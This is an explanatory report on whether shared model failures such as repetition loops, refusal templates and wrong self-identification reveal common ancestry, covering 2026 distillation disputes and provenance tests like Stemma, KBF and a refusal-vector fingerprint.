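A model may also loop when it runs out of knowledge. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models that are now old, by asking them for more facts than existed. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model could repeat colours it had already given, produce a repetitive pattern with small variations, or invent new answers.

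Weaker models mostly repeated answers, while stronger ones mostly invented them. This held whether a model was stronger because it had more parameters, more training text or additional training to follow instructions. It also held when the prompt didn't demand 25 answers. Without that demand, the average number of repeated answers fell from 16.4 in the smallest Pythia models to 9.7 in the largest, while the number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

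The same stages appeared in reverse order within single answers. Pythia-12B typically began a list with correct facts, then gave invented ones, and ended by repeating itself. Random sampling reduced the repetition but produced more invented facts, so sampling settings alone can change which failure an observer sees.

Two models of similar strength might therefore start repeating themselves at about the same point in a long answer, whether or not they are related. Their made-up answers are potentially better evidence of a relationship. Ivgi and colleagues also asked for the works of people who didn't exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. If two models credited this artist with the same made-up title, and few other models did, they would share a specific error. If both then repeated that title to the end of the list, the repetition wouldn't strengthen that evidence.

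### Loops in reasoning models

Severe looping returned with reasoning models, after a period when loops seemed to be disappearing as models improved, as Ivgi and colleagues' results might suggest they would. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested nine reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all nine looped at low temperature. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.) Harder problems caused more loops in most models. One small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

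The researchers explain much of this by what happens when progress is hard to learn and starting again is easy. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the correct next step with probability 1 − p and go back to the beginning with probability p. The correct step varies from problem to problem, and the model can't tell it apart from n − 1 others. The best it can do is to divide the probability evenly, so that each candidate step gets (1 − p)/n. Going back is easy to recognise and keeps its full p. Greedy decoding will therefore choose to go back whenever:

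p > (1 − p)/n

If the probability p of going back to the beginning is 0.3, three equally likely next steps are enough to make going back the most likely choice, because each step gets only about 0.23. The model returns to the beginning, reaches the same point and goes back again.

To test this, the researchers trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a maze with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would never jump back. But the trained network often went back and forth between the start and the fork, and it reached the goal in only 5% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter and the right one was easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

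A second experiment produced loops without any step that was hard to learn. The training examples took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. The network learned this almost perfectly, but it gave some branches slightly too much probability. These errors persisted, so the most probable branch stayed the same between consecutive visits about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore sent the network down the same dead ends repeatedly. It solved 44% of the mazes with greedy decoding and about 99% with random sampling.

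Even a very small amount of repetitive training data made loops harder to escape. When one training example in a thousand showed an endless loop, the network's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those examples. Real training data probably contains a few such sequences, regardless of who assembles it.

A maze is much simpler than a mathematical proof, and the researchers don't claim that these mechanisms explain every loop in real models. More recent work also suggests that models loop when they are stuck. *Circular Reasoning* found that loops begin when a model's reasoning reaches an impasse, and that the model repeats ideas before it repeats words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed attempts at contest problems in which the model returned to a line of reasoning it had already found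 to be wrong. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling. For a model with 7 billion parameters from the same family, the shares were 52% and 38%.

Suppressing verbatim repetition doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes an edit that reduced tight loops in several models. On difficult factual questions, the larger models then tended to correct themselves endlessly instead. One model with 31 billion parameters spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode, which the edit couldn't supply, and at one point wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly".

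These studies also show that looping is a poor guide to whether models are related. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B, but with greedy decoding it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Microsoft's Phi-4 barely looped, while a reasoning model fine-tuned from it looped a great deal. Training can also reduce looping, so a model that never loops may well descend from one that often does. Cardoso and colleagues trained document-reading models to prefer good transcriptions to looping ones, which cut the rate of degenerate output by as much as 87.6%.

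### Seventeen models and a two-token map

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of a few models, often ones the researchers trained themselves. Vera Zúñiga instead compared 17 existing models, which makes it possible to check whether models trained on the same data repeat in the same way.

The method reduces each model to a simple procedure. It starts with two random tokens, say "lamp" and "seven", and takes the model's most probable next token. If that token is "of", the next input is "seven of", and the procedure repeats, always keeping only the last two tokens. Sometimes it reaches a token that is most likely to be followed by itself, and from then on it produces nothing else.

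Vera Zúñiga ran the procedure from 96 random starts for each model. She recorded the share of starts that end in a self-repeating token and the share that end at the model's most common final token, whether or not that token repeats itself. If both shares are at least 30%, the model counts as a "funnel". If the first share is 10% or less, the model has no significant fixed point, and its runs cycle or wander. When the test was repeated with new random starts, each of the 17 models stayed in its original class.

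Eight of the 17 were funnels. They came from seven families and had been trained on five different collections of text. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of funnels came from a single family, so sharing this behaviour would be a very poor sign that two models are related.

The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families from the same laboratory. Both use the transformer architecture, as most language models do, and were trained on The Pile.

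| Model | Starts ending at the most common token | Starts ending in a token that repeats itself | Most common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79% | 80% | newline |
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% | newline |
| Pythia 410M | 45% | 46% | newline |
| Pythia 1B | 41% | 37% | newline |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 46% | 5% | "side" |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 54% | 0% | newline |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 59% | 4% | newline |

In six of the seven models, the most common final token is the newline, the character that starts a new line, but only the Pythia models stay on it. The two larger GPT-Neo models reach it more often than three of the four Pythias do, then move on. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the token a model ends up on depends on the training text, and that whether it stays there depends on something in the trained weights.

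The cause of the difference between these families is unknown. Size doesn't explain it, because each family behaves consistently from its smallest model to its largest. Architecture in the broad sense doesn't explain it either. GPT-Neo and Pythia are both transformers, but GPT-Neo behaves more like RWKV and Mamba, which have quite different designs and were also trained on The Pile. The families also differ in many details of their training, any of which might matter.

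Vera Zúñiga also tested the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for this test, the most common final token had very high inflow, but this is weak support for the theory because common words tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, each final token typically had slightly below-average inflow. Additional tests in Spanish and Korean gave similar results, though a Japanese model's token did have unusually high inflow. The models seem to end up at common tokens regardless of inflow.

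The study has several limitations. It compares finished models without varying their training, so it cannot overturn Li and colleagues' experiment. Pythia is the only funnel among the families trained on The Pile, and another collection might not produce the same split. The window is only two tokens long. In a companion study, the share of starts ending in a self-repeating token fell to zero in four of six models once the window reached 16 tokens. The procedure also uses no prompt, although as few as nine tokens of prompt can change a model's class. Nobody has yet shown that funnels loop more than other models in ordinary use.

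The newline is still a reason for caution about inferring common ancestry. Two models can end up repeating the same token because they learned from the same text, or just because that token is common in nearly all text.

### What the loop repeats

Two models that both loop may repeat completely different things. Looping is usually weak evidence that the models are related, but repeating the same thing can be much stronger evidence if few other models repeat it.

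Kwon and Zou collected loops from 16 models in four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Each model produced 16,000 texts from short openings that suggested no topic, such as "Actually,". The researchers left out the chat template, the markers that normally show which words come from the user. Of the 256,000 texts, 6.8% met the working rule for looping text. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, 1.9%, and Qwen the highest, 10.3%. Once a loop began, it almost always continued to the length limit.

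Every family looped, so an observer who reads enough outputs will find loops in any of these models. A hundred independent outputs would contain at least one loop about 85% of the time at DeepSeek's rate, and almost always at Qwen's. A loop does give a little evidence about which of the two models produced an output, since a random Qwen output is 5.4 times as likely to loop as a random DeepSeek output. But the rates would change with the prompts and settings, and a developer can lower them by fine-tuning.

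The contents of the loops differed far more. GPT-OSS mostly repeated fragments of formatting, and three of them made up 59.5% of its repeated phrases. The most common was the marker that opens or closes a block of code. These three fragments appeared in 0.1% of Qwen's outputs and never in DeepSeek's or Llama's. Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters, compared with 42 for GPT-OSS, and 9% of its looping texts contained Chinese. Some of Llama's loops repeated links to personal social media accounts, and at least one text contained working links.

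Polite phrases were much less distinctive. Kwon and Zou counted four of them, including "let me know" and "feel free to". At least one appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's looping texts and 26.9% of those from GPT-OSS. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and finding such a phrase in a loop gives almost no reason to prefer one family to the other. Both models in the lease example repeated "Let me know if you have any questions", which would fit two Qwen models, two GPT-OSS models, or one of each.

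Small details can make the same phrases more informative. About two-thirds of Qwen's polite loops contained emojis, and none of GPT-OSS's did. An emoji in a polite loop would be strong evidence that the text came from Qwen rather than GPT-OSS, although another company's model might use them just as often. Kwon and Zou's figures cover only four families, and a phrase rare in three of them may be common in families they didn't cover.

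The prompt can also supply the content of a loop. Mahaut and Franzon's natural loop about "Mortal Kombat" followed an opening that advertised a free download of another film. Two unrelated models given that opening might well both repeat download advertisements. A match would be stronger evidence of a common origin or mechanism if the repeated text had no obvious connection with the prompt, or if it included an unusual detail that the prompt didn't contain.

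As with the railway bridge, even a very unusual match could come from a shared web page. If two models looped on links to the same private person's social media page, an investigator would have to find out how widely the links had circulated and whether other models trained on those links also repeat them.

Kwon and Zou also trained a simple classifier to tell which model had written a text. It identified the model's family correctly 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. The researchers had cut each text off where its loop began, so these figures measure how recognisable the models' ordinary writing is, not how well loops alone would identify a model.

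In one of its loops, DeepSeek repeated a mathematics problem and its solution in a data format used for training chat models, with the problem labelled "human" and the solution labelled "gpt". If DeepSeek was reproducing a training example, some of its training data may have come from a GPT model. Kwon and Zou point out that it could equally have made up the example, including the labels.

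## Do shared refusals or mistaken names reveal a shared ancestor?

Most refusal templates are poor evidence that two models are related. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is roughly what anyone would write for a polite chatbot, and a model may give the same reply to thousands of requests. A refusal is more informative when it contains a detail that is wrong for the model giving it, such as a rival company's name. Few developers would include such a detail on purpose, so it resembles a copying error that two scribes would not make independently.

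### Grok and OpenAI's policy

In December 2023, a user of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a screenshot showing that Grok had declined to answer on the grounds of "OpenAI's use case policy", The Hindu reported. The user, Jax Winterbourne, concluded that xAI was "just ripping OpenAI's code base", according to Nairametrics. The Daily Dot reported that Grok also gave OpenAI's support address to people who wanted to report a problem with its answers.

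Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in its training data. In a statement the Daily Dot printed, he added that the problem was very rare and that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

A chatbot's refusal that cites OpenAI's policy is almost no evidence that its maker used OpenAI's code. Training code determines how a model learns, but the model's sentences come mostly from its training text. A company that wrote all its own code might well get this refusal if it trained on ChatGPT's answers, whereas running OpenAI's code on text with no trace of ChatGPT would not produce it. The exception would be a refusal stored as a fixed message in the software around the model.

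Grok almost certainly produced this refusal because it had learned from text that an OpenAI model wrote. A model can learn to cite a policy from such text without having the weights of the model that wrote it, so the refusal doesn't show that Grok and ChatGPT share weights. Grok could have inherited ChatGPT's weights only through a leak or theft, because OpenAI had not released them.

The refusal also doesn't show that xAI deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers. To use invented numbers, if 30% of models deliberately trained on those answers would sometimes cite OpenAI's policy, and 20% of models trained only on recent web pages would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An observer who started at even odds should then put the probability of deliberate training at 60%. The support address hardly changes this, since both details could have come from the same transcripts. The rarity of the problem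 doesn't show that the contact was accidental, because such refusals would also be rare if a developer trained on ChatGPT's answers and deleted most of those that mentioned OpenAI.

Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI is much stronger evidence than the refusal, because he runs xAI and had good reason to deny that it had distilled OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether it had, Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. The lawyer asked if that meant yes, and he said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*. But he didn't say which models he meant, and Babuschkin's account of the 2023 refusal could still be correct.

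### How models come to refuse in the same words

Two models with no weights in common can acquire the same refusal in at least five ways.

| Route | Observations that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Web text | The model produces the sentence even before fine-tuning, and so do unrelated models trained on web pages of the same period |
| Purchased or synthetic training data | The sentence appears in a dataset the developer used, and other models trained on that dataset repeat it |
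| Deliberate distillation | Account records show the developer collecting the other model's answers, and its own model repeats rare answers that never reached the web |
| Similar safety guidelines | The models refuse the same requests for the same reasons, but longer refusals differ in wording and neither names the other's developer |
| A filter in front of the model | The wording never varies, and it disappears when someone runs the model without the filter |

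We can use background models to test whether models pick up ChatGPT's refusals from web text. Those trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should not reproduce its refusals at all, but many trained on later text may.

Purchased data is harder to detect, because a developer can obtain another model's answers without opening an account with its owner. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries, which logged and sold what they wrote. According to the news digest Best of AI, some observers suspected a similar route in Grok's case, in which xAI had fine-tuned it on open datasets of ChatGPT's answers.

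Training on another model's answers can also be legitimate. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow other developers to distil it. A model that refuses in R1's words may therefore have been trained on R1's answers with DeepSeek's permission.

If two companies both tell their models to apologise, decline and offer an alternative, the models will often produce much the same sentence. An investigator could instead make an unusual request that the models need a paragraph to refuse. Models with similar guidelines should then give similar reasons in different words, so the guidelines would not explain an identical paragraph.

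A filter is a separate program that screens requests and returns a fixed message when it blocks one. The model never receives the blocked request. Two companies that buy the same filter will therefore show users identical refusals, and the match is evidence only about the filter.

### Models that name the wrong developer

People often take a model's answer to "Who made you?" as an admission of its origin. By July 2026, many reports had described Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saying that Anthropic had made it. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) covers two researchers' investigation into whether this was true and when various models would present themselves as other models.

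A model's wrong name for itself is stronger evidence of a shared ancestor when unrelated models rarely give that name. A model that has received no instruction about its identity has to answer from its training data, and recent web text contains many assistants that introduce themselves as ChatGPT, so an unrelated model might easily do the same. Suppose instead that a Danish insurance company with a few hundred customers had an assistant called "Orla", and a new model introduced itself as that assistant. Hardly any unrelated model would do that, so the likelihood ratio could be enormous. The ratio for "Claude" presumably falls between those for "ChatGPT" and "Orla". Researchers can measure it by asking a range of background models the same neutral question, in several languages and with no name in the prompt, since a leading question may cause a model to adopt the suggested name.

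According to the article's headline, Kimi no longer presents itself as Claude. This is weak evidence about how Moonshot trained it. A developer can correct a model's name with a few training examples, or with an instruction that the service adds to every conversation, without removing whatever else the model learned from another model's answers.

A chatbot may also give another model's name because the user really is talking to that model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says it counted almost 300,000 requests forwarded through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. It also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests from selected users of coding tools. According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked, and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry outside office hours.

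If the allegation is true, some comparisons of "Kimi" with Claude may have compared Claude with itself. The refusals, mistakes and name would match, but the matches would not be evidence about Kimi's weights or training. It is unclear whether forwarding explains any of the reports about Kimi's name. 林 distinguishes forwarding from distillation, in which the trained model produces its own answers, and notes that published weights let outsiders test a model. An investigator who runs the weights on their own computer and still gets "I am Claude" has ruled out forwarding. If the name appears only in the online service, forwarding is a serious possibility, though the service might also be using a different version of the model.

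### Account records and resemblance

The distillation disputes of 2026 have depended much less on what models say than the public discussion might suggest. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its grounds were records of who had sent the requests:

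- For DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and request metadata led to particular researchers.
- For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

None of this relies on Claude resembling the accused companies' models. The problem of common failures therefore doesn't affect the records, because shared web text would not make one company's staff appear in another company's logs.

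Records of requests show that someone collected a model's answers, but not necessarily that those answers changed a particular model, or by how much. Sometimes the requests also contain evidence of their purpose. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which would reveal what the transcripts were for. In other cases the link between collection and training is an inference. Resemblance between outputs can show that text from one model reached another, but not who collected it or whether the transfer was deliberate.

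Outsiders also have to take the records largely on trust. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its announcements describe the records without reproducing them. OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September 2026, which *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported as a charge of wide-scale distillation by Moonshot. OpenAI's own statement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". That wording is weaker than it sounds, since an observation can fit both an accusation and innocence equally well. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence.

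In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American allegations of distillation in September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports this reply and the advice of the three US security agencies, which includes changing a model's responses when its owner suspects distillation.

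Such changes could also produce much better evidence. A developer could give a suspected account, and nobody else, a harmless but very unusual answer, such as an invented name for a rare moss. If a rival's model later produces that name, the developer can connect a specific error to a specific account, which a shared apology could not do even if both models produced it many times. As with the unpublished bamboo slips in the Llama3-V case, web text would be an unlikely explanation unless somebody had posted the answer online.

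### A fingerprint made from refusals

Someone with access to two models' weights can ignore the wording of refusals and compare what happens inside. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, do this with about 5,000 harmful prompts, which a model ought to refuse, and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer, they record the hidden representation at the last token of every prompt and average it over each set. They then calculate a refusal vector:

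r = (m_harmful − m_harmless)/‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

Here m_harmful and m_harmless are the two averages, and the double bars denote the length of their difference. Dividing by this length keeps only the direction of the difference. If a layer held just two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 0) and the refusal vector would be (1, 0).

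The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle 90% of layers, rescaled to length 1. Xu and Sheng compare two fingerprints by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In a test on 76 models derived from six base families, the method picked the right family every time. The derivatives had been quantised, fine-tuned, merged with other models, or given small sets of extra weights called adapters. The test was easier than the perfect score implies. It offered only six candidates, and the base models ranged from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, so size alone would have eliminated some of them. It also included no pruned models, which have had many of their weights removed. The individual scores are more informative than the overall result.

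| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantised model and its base | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Model with an adapter and its base | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merged model and its base | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Two models altered to stop them refusing | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruned Llama and five other Llama descendants | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Independently trained models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

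Xu and Sheng interpret the near-zero scores in the last row as a sign that each family has distinctive refusal behaviour. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on refusals, is that the random weights a model starts from, rather than its training, determine which position in a hidden representation does which job. Suppose a second two-number model works like the one above, except that the two positions are swapped. Its refusal vector is (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, so the two models would look unrelated even if they refused every request in identical words.

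Real models have thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions will almost always be nearly at right angles. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, and the cosine between random directions in that many dimensions has a typical size (root mean square) of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Xu and Sheng report scores for all 28 pairs of eight independently trained models, and their typical size is 0.015. The fingerprints of unrelated models are thus about as similar as random directions, so we should expect separately trained models to score near zero whether or not they refuse alike.

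On this view, the score tracks inherited weights, which fits several other results. The two models altered to stop them refusing still scored about 0.5, far above any unrelated pair. If the score mainly measured how a model refuses, their scores should have fallen much closer to zero. Two other methods, HuRef and REEF, use weights or internal representations without singling out refusals, and they also identified every family correctly in a smaller comparison.

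The result for a distilled model fits too, although Xu and Sheng explain it differently. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against four of its Llama relatives. They attribute the reduced score to distillation, which they describe as passing on knowledge without preserving the original weights. But DeepSeek made this model by further training a Llama model on R1's answers, so it inherited Llama's weights. The score measures how much of that inheritance remains and doesn't compare the model with R1, which supplied the answers.

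Two experiments would test the argument. The first is to train a model from fresh random weights until it copies Llama's refusals word for word. If the argument is right, the model's similarity to Llama should still be near 0. The second is to repeat the calculation with a contrast unrelated to safety, such as recipes and poems. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as in whether a model should refuse them, and Xu and Sheng report no control for this. If recipes and poems identified model families equally well, the method would not depend on refusals.

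The fingerprint is especially useful to investigators because a common refusal template cannot inflate its score. A high score is strong evidence of shared weights. A score near zero is weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, and it is no evidence against distillation into fresh weights. So even if outsiders had been able to inspect both Grok and ChatGPT, the test could not have distinguished Babuschkin's account from deliberate distillation.

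Heavy modification makes descent harder to detect. The pruned Llama's scores of 0.29 to 0.34 are still good evidence of descent, since they are about ten times the highest score for any unrelated pair. But Xu and Sheng also propose a compressed version of the fingerprint, which owners could publish without revealing their weights. With this version, the pruned model scored between 0.08 and 0.16 against its relatives, while unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.125, so the two ranges overlap. If their suggested cosine-similarity cutoff of 0.2 were applied to the compressed scores, it would reject all of the pruned model's relatives.

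A copier could hide a stolen model's origin more effectively by swapping positions consistently throughout the model than by pruning it. The swaps would leave the model's outputs unchanged but could reduce its similarity to the original to nearly zero. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they have not tested the fingerprint against attacks designed to defeat it.

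## How do lineage tests keep common behaviour from passing as ancestry?

The refusal-vector fingerprint requires access to a model's weights, but many suspect models are available only through a service that returns text. For those, an investigator has to compare answers. Any two language models give many of the same answers, so a lineage test has to estimate how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

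### Next-token agreement

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short, random prompts to a source model and a suspect model, and measure how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", since almost any model would continue with "be".

How often the suspect agrees with the source means little by itself, because fine-tuning may change a descendant slightly or a great deal, and unrelated models sometimes agree too. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of background models, which other developers trained independently for similar purposes. If the source writes Python code from French instructions, the ideal background models do the same. The researchers classify the suspect as a descendant only if it agrees with the source significantly more often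 than with every background model.

In trials on more than 600 public models, with 3,000 prompts for each, 90% to 95% of the test's positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Oddly, positive verdicts became less reliable as the number of prompts grew. On the larger of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts lowered the share of positive verdicts that were correct from 95% to 92%, although it raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%.

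A significance test can rule out luck as the cause of a resemblance, but it can't rule out other causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a suspect agrees with the source on 35% of prompts and with the closest background model on 33%. With 1,000 prompts, luck would produce a gap this large about 17% of the time, so the gap doesn't count as evidence of descent. With 10,000 prompts, luck would produce it only about 0.1% of the time, so it does count. But the suspect may really agree with the source slightly more often because the two trained on similar text.

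Lineage tests rely heavily on background models to keep common behaviour from passing as ancestry. With only four background models, chosen at random, 55% of positive verdicts were correct in a collection of general-purpose models. In a more varied collection, which included medical models, coding models and some very small ones, fewer than 10% were correct. Two unrelated medical models may agree far more often with each other than with any general-purpose model, so a test without medical background models could easily misclassify them as related.

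Most degenerate failures are unlikely to affect this test, because a loop can't form in a single token and short random prompts rarely call for a refusal. But if a fault made both the source and the suspect begin every answer with a newline, they would agree on every prompt. The test would then report descent with great confidence, unless one of the background models had the same fault and so agreed with the suspect just as often. An investigator who suspects such a fault therefore needs background models deliberately degraded in the same way.

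Choosing better prompts also helps. In a second version of the test, Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 candidate prompts at a time and kept the one on which the source and background models disagreed most. In one collection, the two most similar pretrained models agreed on 64% of ordinary prompts but only 16% of the selected ones. The test then needed about 500 prompts to do as well as it had with 3,000.

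### Stemma's rules

Zhang and colleagues use a much more selective method, Stemma, which relies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Two models may phrase the same answer in many ways, but their choices among four options are easy to compare.

Stemma first finds a question format that suits each model, because a healthy model can look broken if the format is unfamiliar. It tries formats on a separate set of questions and rejects those in which the model strongly favours one letter. From the rest, it picks the one that yields the most readable answers.

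Stemma then tests the source model on 3,000 questions, each in four versions. The options rotate so that each appears once under every letter from A to D. Suppose a question asks which metal gives a certain glass its colour, and the source wrongly chooses nickel. The question can stay only if the source chooses nickel in all four versions. A model that always answers "A" would pick a different metal each time, so none of its answers would qualify.

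The source must also give nickel a clearly higher probability than copper. If the two were almost equally probable, a little fine-tuning could reverse the choice, and a true descendant would no longer match.

Next, Stemma discards every question that the source answers correctly, since competent models share correct answers whatever their history. Editors of manuscripts follow the same rule when they group copies by shared errors. Some wrong answers are popular too, so Stemma also puts the questions to a background model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. If that model also often chooses nickel, Stemma discards the question.

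The 40 best remaining questions form the source's fingerprint. None of these choices uses the suspect's answers, so nobody can pick questions because the suspect happens to match on them. The suspect then answers each question in all four versions, which gives 160 answers:

score = (answers that match the source's choice)/160

A response with no readable answer counts as a non-match. A suspect that loops, refuses or returns nothing on all 160 attempts therefore scores 0, even if the source often breaks down in the same way. A suspect that answers "A" every time scores exactly 25%, because the source's choice appears as option A in one version out of four. Random guessing also scores 25% on average.

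Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the selection with three models from Alibaba. The source was Qwen-2.5-7B, the related suspect was its instruction-tuned version, and the unrelated suspect was Qwen3-1.7B. For this illustration, they averaged over the rotated versions of each question so that each question counted once.

| Questions | Matches with the related model | Matches with the unrelated model |
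|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 32 | 21 |
| 40 chosen by Stemma | 39 | 10 |

The related model matched only about 1.5 times as often as the unrelated one on random questions, but 3.9 times as often on the selected questions. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in the unrelated model's matches to the number expected from guessing.

### How often does Stemma raise a false alarm?

In a fuller test, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 source models with other public models, making 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. To make the test harder, they included some unrelated pairs with similar architectures and training recipes. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967, meaning a randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time.

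A developer accused of copying will care about the false-alarm rate, the share of unrelated pairs that a test flags as related. With the cutoff set to keep this rate at or below 1%, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). That cutoff is uncertain because 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs is fewer than seven, so a few unusual pairs could have moved it.

At that cutoff, an alarm is about 88 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one, but the probability that a flagged pair is related also depends on the prior odds. In the imaginary collection where one pair in a hundred is related, an alarm would raise that probability from 1% to about 47%. Zhang and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should attribute a model on Stemma's score alone.

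Stemma's advantage over other methods depends partly on how the investigator formats the questions. On the same 770 pairs, the next-token test detected only 19% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In many of these pairs, the source model received plain text and the suspect model received the same text inside a chat template, which can change a model's first token without changing its answer. When every model received plain text, the next-token test had a slightly higher AUC than Stemma, 0.988 against 0.965. Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1% false-alarm rate, 90% compared with 82% for the best other method.

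Stemma also remained accurate when the researchers changed how they ran the suspect models, for example by adding role-play instructions or retrieved documents, or by using different decoding settings. Across 1,260 pairs tested this way, it detected 93.5% of the related ones at a 1% false-alarm rate.

One background model was nearly as good as three in Stemma, where background models only help to choose the questions and the standard comes from the hundreds of unrelated pairs. Nikolić and colleagues had poor results with small sets, but their next-token test uses background models to set the standard that the suspect has to beat.

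### Damaged descendants

Counting invalid outputs as non-matches can make a test miss a true descendant that is badly damaged. Suppose a developer copies a model and quantises it so crudely that 40% of its answers are unreadable. If 90% of the readable answers still match the source, the score is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If 80% of the answers are unreadable, the score at the same match rate falls to 18%, which is lower than an unrelated model would get by answering "A" every time.

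A low score can therefore mean either that the suspect model is unrelated or that it is too damaged to test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Stemma may not suit weaker models, because it assumes a model can handle multiple-choice questions reliably. An investigator can reduce the ambiguity by reporting the number of invalid outputs beside the score. A score of 18% is good evidence against descent if no outputs were invalid, but very little evidence if 128 were.

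Excluding invalid outputs from the calculation would create a worse problem. A suspect model that produced only eight readable answers, seven of which matched, would score 88%. With so few answers, an unrelated model could sometimes score that high by luck, and this would become more likely the more often it broke down.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out unreadable answers because it tests for difference rather than resemblance. It checks whether a company that resells access to a well-known model is secretly serving a cheaper one. The investigator asks for obscure figures that the genuine model gives consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong, and flags the reseller if too many of its answers differ. If unreadable answers counted as differences, a faulty connection could make an honest reseller look dishonest. Stemma and KBF treat unreadable answers in opposite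 ways, but both do so to keep those answers from supporting an accusation.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Fang and colleagues excluded replacements from a more expensive tier because a reseller would not save money by using them. Their measurements also show that an obscure question is not enough to make an answer distinctive. Other models matched the genuine model's answers 78% to 96% of the time on well-known facts, and still matched them 44% to 79% of the time on the obscure figures. The genuine models repeated their own earlier answers on the obscure figures 84% to 93% of the time.

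### Comparison with documented relationships

*TokenPrint* removes common behaviour by subtraction. It gives two models the same 250 prompts, most of them about facts, and lists the 20 next tokens to which each model gives the highest probability. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two. Two lists that share eight tokens contain 32 different tokens, so they score 8/32, or 0.25.

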